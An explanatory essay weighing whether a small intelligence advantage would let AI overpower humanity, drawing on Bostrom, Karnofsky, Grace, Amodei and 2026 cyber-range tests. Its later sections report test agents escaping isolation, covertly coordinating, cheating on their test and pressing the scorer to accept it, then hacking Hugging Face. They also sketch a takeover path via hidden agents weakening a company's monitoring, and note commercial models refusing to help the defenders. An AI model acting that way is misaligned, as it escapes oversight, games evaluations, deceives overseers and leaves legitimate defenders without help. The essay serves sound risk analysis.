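# How much smarter than humans an AI must be to be dangerous, and whether greater intelligence brings greater morality

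## What is being asked, and what the terms mean

Researchers in AI safety study how artificial intelligence (AI) might do harm and how to prevent it. Their gravest worry is that people will one day build an AI that escapes human control and then takes power from humanity or kills everyone. This worry is older than the field. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Most later versions of the worry have centred on intelligence. The reasoning is that people dominate other animals because people are cleverer, so a machine cleverer than people would dominate people.

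That reasoning leaves three questions open. Would an AI have to be vastly more intelligent than people to overpower them, or only slightly more? Would a more intelligent AI also be more moral? And if an AI were superior to us, would that justify its replacing us?

### How the questions depend on one another

To be dangerous in this way, an AI needs the power to overcome people and some reason to do it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival), sets out the usual argument before criticizing it. The argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that most of those goals will probably be terrible by human standards, and that systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from humans. How much smarter an AI must be matters mainly to the last claim. Grace mentions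 that a quick catastrophe could come from exceptionally intelligent AI, but also from "highly destructive ideas being available to minds only mildly beyond our own". A slower one could come as AI systems gradually gathered power and resources.

An AI could act against people in pursuit of some other goal, without hating them or loving power. Writers on the subject distinguish a *final goal*, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only as a means. Müller and Cannon (2021) retell an example from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. A computer has the goal of playing the best possible chess. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it will play no chess at all if someone switches it off. It seeks electricity only as a means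 to play chess, but people who also wanted the electricity would be in its way. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very wide range of final goals would give an intelligent agent instrumental goals of this kind.

An AI is *misaligned* when its goals conflict with what its makers, or people in general, want. Misalignment is a matter of degree. Grace points out that people's values also differ, so a future controlled by an AI whose values differed from yours about as much as your neighbour's do would probably be no worse, from your point of view, than one controlled by your neighbour.

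If greater intelligence brought better morals, people would have less to fear from a smarter AI, and it would hardly matter how large an advantage it needed to defeat humans. The philosophers Müller and Cannon write that an ethical superintelligence would pose no existential risk unless ending the human species were the most ethical thing to do, in which case "we should probably not call this a risk".

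That exception matters because of *successionism*, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. If some version of this view is true, an AI that pushed us aside might have done nothing anyone should regret. This also means that a moral AI isn't automatically safe, since a perfectly moral AI would spare us only if sparing us were right.

The size of the advantage also matters to the question about morality. A small lead might be enough for an AI to overpower people, while intelligence might bring morality only at levels far above the human one. A dangerous period would then come before the safe one, and people might not survive to benefit from the later machines' morality. So even if greater intelligence does bring greater morality, AI could still be dangerous unless it becomes moral before it is able to overpower people.

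The replacement question needs one more term, *moral status*, which a being has when its interests count morally for its own sake. Most people grant some moral status to a dog and none to a pocket calculator, although the calculator is much better at arithmetic. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom deliberately leaves open whether a superintelligent machine would have conscious experience. He allows, in a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, that the answer might matter greatly for some moral questions. An AI could therefore surpass us in ability without behaving better than we do, and it could surpass us in both without having any interests for us to weigh against our own. Anyone who claims that a superior AI may replace us needs to say which kind of superiority they mean.

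### Two senses of "intelligence"

Whether intelligence brings morality depends a lot on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is the *instrumental* sense, which is skill at finding and carrying out means to whatever goals an agent has. Many others use the word similarly. Müller and Cannon report that in 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed more than 70 definitions of intelligence into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

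Decision theory gives this idea an exact form. Suppose an agent is considering an act *a*. Each possible outcome *o* has some probability *p(o | a)* of following from that act, and a utility *u(o)*, which is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of the act is the sum, over all the outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p(o | a)* × *u(o)*

On this theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Instrumental intelligence helps the agent estimate the probabilities well and think of acts worth considering. The utilities are an input, so a surgeon and a poisoner can both use the formula, and nothing in it gives the poisoner a reason to want something else. Müller and Cannon remark that revising one's utilities plays a very minor part even in theories of how people *ought* to decide.

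Yet people do revise what they want, and many would call that part of intelligence. In the *reflective* sense, intelligence also includes judging which goals are worth having. Müller and Cannon call this "general intelligence", a phrase that other writers use for mere breadth of skill. Their example is an adult playing chess with a young child. The adult may reflect that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up. A program that only searches for strong moves can't do either of these things.

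Bostrom borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that illustrates the difference between the two senses. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather face great suffering next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. But the man might be a brilliant planner, who books all his dental work for Tuesdays and declines the anaesthetic to save money. He would then have plenty of intelligence in the instrumental sense but, if Parfit is right, seriously lack it in the reflective sense. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit is right, because he needs only the point that such a man can be intelligent in the instrumental sense.

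From here on, "intelligence" is used in the instrumental sense. Bostrom prefers this sense for a practical reason that seems good: it is the most relevant one for working out what a system would do, and a system that failed every test of wisdom could still be very powerful.

Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, does make it much easier, though, to accept the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon suspect that the argument for AI risk switches between two meanings of intelligence. They think the orthogonality thesis is true only of intelligence in this instrumental sense, while the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is plausible only for a mind that can also reflect on its goals. Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence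 is enough for both claims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) distinguishes intelligence from values much as Bostrom does, but denies that the two are separable in anything that evolved, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. A definition can't settle these disagreements, but it can prevent misunderstandings about what each side means by intelligence.

### From a small advantage to superintelligence

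*Human-level AI* means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled person can do from a computer. Bostrom defined *superintelligence* in 2014 as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of such systems, similarly describes it in its petition as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, September 2026).

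Grace sets the bar much lower. The "superhuman" systems in her version of the danger argument are merely "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". That is a *small advantage*, which means being somewhat, but not vastly, better than the best humans at most tasks that matter. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, considers a similar level, an AI that modestly exceeds human ability across almost all economically meaningful tasks. It argues that this stage deserves more attention than the godlike machines that dominate most discussions, because people will need to know how to manage systems smarter than themselves by the time the first ones appear, and those will probably be only a little smarter.

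These definitions differ so much that an argument about one kind of machine may fail for the other. Even if a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would defeat humanity, a machine that only just meets Grace's definition might not. And proving that one slightly superhuman machine would lose does not weaken Bostrom's case.

Bostrom also divides superintelligence into three forms, which makes it even harder to say how much smarter one mind is than another. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. The standard example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. The copy's individual thoughts need not be any cleverer than those of the person it came from. At ten thousand times the speed of the original, according to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.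 At a million times the speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects. The definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* requires their joint performance to vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, which rules out every existing company and university. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), also excluded companies and the scientific community. A collective does best on work that divides into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better.

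A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, much as humans can do things that no chimpanzee could do, even with unlimited time. This is probably what most people picture when they hear the word "superintelligence".

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the forms on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit faster than one. It isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually bring about the others, so in the long run all of them could do the same things. They could not do so in the short run, which may matter a great deal in a struggle for control.

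The term "small advantage" can mislead because an AI's advantage may be small in only one of these forms. Bostrom estimates that digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and he observes that software is easy to duplicate. An AI only slightly better than people in quality might therefore still think far faster than any person and exist in a great many copies. Some writers argue that even AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity by numbers alone.

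### No single threshold

Even within one form, ability varies from task to task. Computers beat people at multiplying large numbers by an astronomical factor. *Intermediate Superintelligence* notes that the best chess program also beats the best human nearly every time, but by a much smaller margin. Häggström suggests treating intelligence as having many dimensions, so that an agent becomes more intelligent only if it gains on at least one of them and loses on none. When the same rule is used to compare two minds, it often can't rank them. Under that rule, a machine that is far better than us at mathematics but slightly worse at reading social cues is neither more nor less intelligent than we are.

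Some of the unevenness comes from the tasks themselves. Grace calls the room above human performance "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because a competent adult already plays it perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, because the atmosphere is chaotic and, past a certain point, more intelligence doesn't extend the forecast. There is more headroom in work limited by thinking time, and in jobs for which humans have clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. In contests, a better player gets more of what there is to win, even though the total stays the same. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but doesn't think this is obvious.

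"Smarter than humans" may mean smarter than an unaided individual or smarter than an expert with good software. Grace argues that the fair comparison is between an AI and a person with the best available AI tools. In her example, an autonomous art-making system would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who had an image generator. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gave CBS News a far more demanding example of superintelligence, a cluster of AIs that is smarter than all eight billion of us together.

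The state of AI in late 2026 shows that an overall comparison with human intelligence settles little about danger. In the same CBS News article, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans", and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that people still have the upper hand in skills such as multitasking. Tegmark thought that we are very close to being outsmarted. None of them cited a test, so these are expert impressions. The article also described a recent incident in which an AI model under test at OpenAI went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Mitchell could be right about general capabilities even though this happened. To overpower people, an AI needs an advantage at whatever tasks decide such a conflict, and it might have that while remaining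 worse than an ordinary office worker at many others.

*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* argues that AI can be dangerous even if the word "intelligence" is vague, just as a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that a missing definition makes the danger unreal. It helps less with the question of how much smarter an AI must be to be dangerous, because answering that requires saying what is being measured.

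## The case that a small advantage, or none, is enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks that AI with only human-level intelligence could defeat humanity, because there could be so many copies of it. He made the argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us.

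Karnofsky leaves aside the AI systems' motives. He asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building systems with human-like skill at research and planning that work together to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. This assumes a lot, especially that the AIs would work together. But it separates ability from motive, and anyone who is sure that humans would win has much less reason to worry about the motives.

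### Karnofsky's calculation

The argument starts from how companies make AI models. *Training* a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and this takes far more computing than running the finished model does. Karnofsky compares it to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop and costs each user very little to run. The computers that did the training are still there afterwards, and their owner can use them to run copies of the new model. The number of copies they could keep running for a year is

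copies = *C* ÷ (*r* × *s*)

where *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations that training took, *r* is the number of operations per second that one copy needs, and *s* is the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷.

Karnofsky based his inputs on researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and run an AI of this kind. He set *C* at 10³⁰ and *r* at 10¹⁴. Dividing *C* by *r* gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million. He points out that this is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion, by his estimate.

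So in the first year, working-age people would still outnumber copies by about sixteen to one. Karnofsky's conclusion is about a population of AIs comparable to humanity's or larger, so his argument also requires the number of copies to grow. The copies could do well-paid work, such as science, software engineering or financial trading, and use the income to rent or buy more hardware. They could also research how to run AI more efficiently, so that the same hardware would support more copies. Each gain would help produce the next. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

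People would own most of the hardware during this growth, so it depends partly on their allowing it. Karnofsky expects they would, because it would be profitable. He offers only a loose example of how the AIs' numbers would then turn into power. The AIs acquire property and servers that people can't easily switch off, perhaps with help from human allies they have persuaded, paid or threatened. There they accumulate money and military technology until they can win. He thinks a more cautious world, in which people run only a few human-level AIs, would be dangerous too, because one escaped system could multiply across the world's many computers. He borrows a description of this from the researcher Carl Shulman: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

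Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, but many people in the industry now expect it earlier. An earlier date lowers the estimated number of copies, because companies will have less hardware by then. If training took 10²⁸ operations, a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, and each copy needed as much computing power as he assumed, the same calculation would give about 3 million copies instead of 300 million.

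He also imagined a single AI made in one enormous training run, though he said this was a simplification. In fact, several companies train rival models and use much of their hardware to serve customers, so it seems less likely that one developer would suddenly have a workforce the size of a large country's. This may not change the total number of copies much, because the copies serving customers count too.

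### The same sum with figures from 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could do anything a person can do from a computer. He thinks it might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. Amodei assumes that AI has some advantage in quality, whereas Karnofsky assumed none.

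Amodei gives the result of the division without the inputs. He says the hardware that trained the model could run "millions" of instances of it, which fits the size of the computer clusters projected for about 2027, and that each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Karnofsky's copies think at human speed, so a fair comparison multiplies the number of Amodei's instances by their speed. One million instances at 10 times human speed do as much thinking as 10 million people, and five million at 100 times human speed do as much as 500 million. The upper end of Amodei's range is therefore about as large as Karnofsky's estimate, with far fewer copies. With a fixed amount of hardware, a developer can to some extent choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones.

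Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should think if a "country of geniuses" suddenly appeared. It has 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and they take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He believes this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He bases this on a historical comparison rather than on the numbers. People had the same worry about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, he says, and the AI country would be much smarter than either. He thinks the most important question is whether it would choose to take over, and he rejects the claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power.

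### Other advantages at equal ability

An AI no cleverer than a person could still get more done, partly because it doesn't need to rest. A copy that runs without stopping works 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. If the copies worked at an employee's pace, Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years would equal about 1.3 billion years of full-time human work. He leaves this advantage out of his comparisons.

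Copying an expert AI is also quick, whereas each human surgeon or senior engineer takes decades to train. Steve Newman, the software engineer who wrote *Intermediate Superintelligence*, observes that human projects often have to wait for the one team member who understands some part of the work. A team of AIs could copy that member, memories included, as many times as needed. Newman adds that AI systems might share memories directly, while people have to write reports and hold meetings. He guesses that such advantages could make AIs several times more productive than people of equal intelligence and experience, but he offers no measurements.

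A shared goal could be worth even more in a conflict. Armies and companies spend a lot of effort on getting people with different interests to work together, and they often fail. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may well want the same things. But if each copy wanted only to succeed at its own task, the copies would be rivals. Newman says that AIs wouldn't play politics or put their own interests first, provided people have managed to align them. Karnofsky is worried about the opposite case, and he simply assumes that the AIs coordinate.

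These advantages don't multiply without limit, because some work can't go faster however many minds are available. Newman's examples include an assembly-line worker, who can't outpace the line, and an AI researcher, who has to wait for expensive experiments to finish. A million Einsteins on one project would, he thinks, spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. Amodei likewise allows that the response time of the physical world may slow his geniuses down. A standard formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much this can matter. If a fraction *f* of a job can be done *k* times faster and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

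1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k*)

Suppose a weapons project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for tests. Thinking a hundred times faster would make the project only about nine times faster, and no speed of thought could make it more than ten times faster. Being nine times faster would still be a very large advantage in a war. The AIs' gain therefore depends heavily on how much of the struggle is thinking.

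### How small edges compound

The argument so far assumes that AIs are equal to humans or only somewhat better in ability, but have a large advantage in numbers or speed. Another argument is that a small lead in ability can itself be dangerous, because an AI that is slightly better at each step of a task can be much better at the task overall.

Newman explains this with a model of how people do complicated work. They divide a task into smaller tasks, and divide those again, until each step is simple enough to do without further planning. A less able worker can lose time at every layer. If a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. In general, someone who is slower by a factor of *k* at each of *n* layers is slower by a factor of *k*ⁿ overall. A worker who is 20% slower at each layer takes about two and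 a half times as long over five layers, and more than six times as long over ten.

Newman illustrates the value of a good plan with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet, and the problem is to find how far the fly travels. One method is to sum the infinite series of its trips, the first of which is 12 miles and each later one a fifth as long as the one before. Another is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The second method takes seconds, and a person who doesn't see it may never finish. But Newman also tells the story that the great mathematician John von Neumann answered the puzzle at once and then explained that he had summed the series, which suggests that enough speed can make up for a bad plan.

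Errors compound in the same way. If a plan has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the plan, then the plan succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With 100 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 0.6% of the time. The two agents would look nearly equal on single steps, but the first completes the plan about sixty times as often.

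The effect is this large only when the task is close to the limit of what the agents can do. Two agents with success rates of 80% and 84% per step will both almost always fail a hundred-step plan, and two with rates above 99.99% will both almost always complete it. The calculation also assumes that nobody can correct a mistake. If the 95% agent notices every failure and can retry each step once, its chance of failing a step falls to 0.25%, and it completes the whole plan about 78% of the time. Human organizations rely on this kind of checking, so they can be much more reliable than their members.

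The unforgiving version seems closer to a secret attempt to seize power, since getting caught once may end it. That helps the humans, because an AI that needed a hundred secret steps and got away with each one 99% of the time would still probably be caught. But it also means that a small improvement in the AI could raise its chances from nearly hopeless to fairly good, and people watching it do single tasks might hardly notice a difference.

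### What AI systems did in 2026

None of the AI systems of 2026 is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but some can carry out long attacks on computer networks without human help. This is some evidence that an AI can be dangerous with only a small advantage over humans, or none.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes it as a small network of about 20 machines. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later testing the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 attempts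 at a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. Under the simple model above, finishing 32 steps 60% of the time implies a success rate of about 98.4% per step. With a 90% success rate per step, an attacker would finish only about 3% of the time.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results from a much harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had earlier had the best result on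 The Last Ones in the comparison The Decoder describes. Newman had predicted that AI would jump like this from incompetent to highly competent at a kind of task within one generation. The test didn't measure the underlying difference in ability, so it can't prove that a *small* edge was responsible.

The results are much weaker evidence about real organizations, and weaker still about a whole society. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits that AISI itself reported. OpenAI's usual safeguards and one of the network's standard protections were off, and nobody, human or AI, was responding to the attack. The goal was narrow, the network was small, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI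 can reliably break into any well-defended organization. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the test also doesn't provide evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

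The test also allows a rough check on Karnofsky's assumption that copies are cheap to run. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. Running one copy around the clock for a year would therefore cost about $96,000. A million copies would cost $96 billion, which the largest companies could conceivably spend. Karnofsky's 300 million would cost about $29 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States. A developer using its own hardware would pay less than a customer does, and prices may fall. Still, Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on growth, because a population that size would require either much more hardware or much more efficient models than exist today.

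### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models attacked the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it used only for internal research, with some safeguards switched off. The models ran as *agents*, meaning that they could take actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out. OpenAI describes the attack as unintended and as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

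The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Cotra, whose report Karnofsky based his sum on, was one of the investigators and gives a personal account in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart from one another, but they found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack.

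*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any of their test's tasks. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheating. According to Cotra, most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. Early reports had said instead that the agents wanted the answers to the test.

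The agents' cooperation is the part of the incident that matters most for Karnofsky's argument, because he had to assume that AIs would cooperate. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and had not asked them to help one another. Yet some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn something. Cotra reports that the agents often pressed one another to make such sacrifices and didn't leave the work to others. This one incident makes Karnofsky's assumption less far-fetched than it was in 2022, but it doesn't show that AI systems from rival companies, doing different jobs, would unite against people. These agents all faced the same kind of test and could all gain from the same trick.

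The attack achieved little. The intrusion lasted about four days, including one quiet day, and the agents took parts of three datasets of solutions to a different test, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, before OpenAI contacted it. The leading Western commercial models refused to help reconstruct the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model on their own machines. One company's security team, with the help of an AI system, thus stopped hundreds of cooperating agents. Those agents were not trying to hold on to anything or gain power over anyone, so their failure to do so is weak evidence of what they could have managed. There were also far fewer of them than in Karnofsky's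 calculation, which involves about 250,000 copies for each agent in the incident.

Cotra nevertheless thinks the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. This is her judgement of how far the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness had come, as nobody has a scale for measuring these. A commenter under her post listed possible routes to a takeover, such as biological weapons or a sudden robot uprising, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Cotra's own forecast for that period is more limited. She thinks agents will probably become *capable* of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

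From there she sketches a path to a takeover. The hidden agents would weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models as the company built them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company, and by then governments and armies might depend on its systems. At the start the AIs would only have to outwit the people assigned to watch them, and a small advantage might be enough for that. They would never have to fight eight billion people at once. The later stages would work only if people kept handing over work and nobody discovered the operation for a long time. The July incident provides no evidence about either condition, though Cotra worries that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

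### Whether a small advantage would stay small

Some researchers think it hardly matters whether a small advantage would be enough, because no AI would have only a small advantage for long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal, but a developer can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. AI systems could also redesign themselves, and each improvement might make them better at finding the next, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

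MIRI's main historical evidence comes from games. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against a human professional to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how people play and surpassed every human player after three days of training. If general ability developed like this, AI would pass through the range of human intelligence so quickly that people would have little time to find out whether a slightly smarter machine could beat them.

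Go may be an unusually favourable case, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times, which isn't possible for a task like running a country. Even in games the change can be slower. A chess program first beat a grandmaster in a tournament game in 1988, but none won a match against the world champion until 1997. Newman expects the period of slightly superhuman AI to last years, if not decades. He argues that AI research involves a lot of routine work and slow experiments, and that it may become harder and harder to push ability much beyond that of a talented human.

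The pace of recent progress supports MIRI's view more than that of Newman, who wrote when GPT-4 was new. By one of METR's measures, AI capability in software engineering has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024, Help Net Security reports. If that continued, an eightfold gain would take a little over a year. In April 2026, an AI completed AISI's weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten a network that AISI had expected to remain unbeaten into the following year. But these measures cover programming and hacking, where a system can easily check its own work. Progress in politics or military strategy could be much slower.

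Karnofsky's own view lies between the two. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he said he expected months or years to pass between near-human-level AI and AI that advances science very fast. He thought one could make the whole case for extreme concern even assuming that AI would never be smarter than a human, and that arguments about superintelligence often sidetrack people who might accept this simpler case. He also reminded listeners that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

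He also saw that large numbers of human-level AIs, if willing to cooperate, might help people by doing the equivalent of thousands of years of AI safety research in a few months. Newman similarly hopes that people will use the intermediate period to practise managing AI. Both hopes depend on the AIs of that period being trustworthy or too weak to defeat humans. If Karnofsky is right about numbers, they might not be too weak, and people would be practising when a serious mistake could already be fatal.

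## The case that a small advantage is not enough

Most critics of arguments like Karnofsky's deny that a machine somewhat cleverer than people would therefore be more powerful. Power also comes from money, allies, legal rights and control of physical things, and humans start with nearly all of these. This objection doesn't assume that AI will stay weak.

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the EA Forum, recounts a conversation that shows how easily people confuse the two. The writer had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. It doesn't if intelligence means only *skill* at reaching goals. A president may be no more skilled than a shopkeeper and still achieve more, because an army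 obeys him. But under that definition, anyone who thinks a cleverer AI would overpower us has to explain how its skill would beat the army.

Grace doubts that skill usually wins such contests. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a modest reward for a large difference in test scores. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace sees no general reason why a more intelligent rival should keep gaining on one that starts with more of everything else.

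Grace rejects the reply that humans are too alike for such comparisons to tell us much, because in chess the best and worst human players may be as far apart as an amateur is from someone moving at random. A better reply is that Mensa's members cannot copy themselves or think a hundred times faster than everyone else, and few of them want to rule the world. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if a chip needed a thousand steps to match each firing of a neuron. Grace's evidence therefore applies most to an AI that thinks slightly better than people and has no other advantage, such as speed.

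### The comparison with other apes

People often argue that intelligence brings power by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Our brains are built much like theirs, yet chimpanzees' survival now depends on us. Some conclude that a machine slightly smarter than humans would have a similarly large advantage over us.

Human history makes it doubtful that a small advantage in intelligence would be enough. For hundreds of thousands of years, humans had little more power than chimpanzees. Humans' most useful technologies began to accumulate only in the last several thousand years, which is too recent for better brains to be the main explanation. Grace thinks humans became powerful because they share their discoveries and save them up over generations. She writes that human-level intelligence without a culture gets you "nearly nothing". To illustrate, she imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may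 struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an ordinary modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can use the inventions of millions of dead people and trade with billions of living ones.

She also suggests that the small differences between ape brains and ours may include whatever made us good at communicating. If so, our large gain in power came from becoming able to build a culture at all. An AI that learns from human writing already benefits from that gain, and a slightly better brain wouldn't give it the same gain again.

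The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with a genius like John von Neumann working on it. Grace thinks that people who expect a somewhat superhuman AI to invent much better weapons by itself are confusing the achievements of a person with those of a society, and are wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand". She allows an exception for problems that depend on the best individual mind. If no mathematician can solve a certain problem, adding more mathematicians of the same ability may not help, and the first AI that solves it has surpassed the whole profession.

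AIs can also pool knowledge and cooperate, and Grace's best guess is that they would do both better than people. That would put them in an even stronger position than their individual intelligence suggests. But she notes that people also learn by copying habits and working beside others, and that a factory contains know-how nobody has written down. An AI might have less access to this kind of knowledge.

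So her objection works well against a single, isolated genius but badly against Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, who could staff a few thousand Manhattan Projects. Grace recognizes that the danger depends heavily on how much AI there is. AI probably couldn't take over if all of it together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann, but it probably could if it amounted to a million human civilizations. She hopes for a long period in which AI does only a tiny share of the world's thinking, so that people can get used to dealing with its attempts to gain power.

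### People with tools, and tasks with little room

Since people can use AI too, Grace compares an independent AI agent with a person who has an equally good AI tool. The agent can keep the final goal in view at every step, and it doesn't lose time passing work back and forth. But these advantages may matter little for large, slow decisions. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than other people, but won't choose a better mortgage, because anyone choosing a mortgage would use a calculator. Grace suspects that the same is true of advanced science, and that agents would have their clearest lead in fast-moving situations.

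A commenter under her post objects that two AIs working together would beat a human and an AI, because the AIs communicate faster and the human would be a "third wheel". That seems right wherever the human slows decisions without improving them. The argument from tools also assumes that people have trustworthy tools when they need them. When Hugging Face's staff were responding to the July 2026 break-in, the leading Western commercial models refused to help them.

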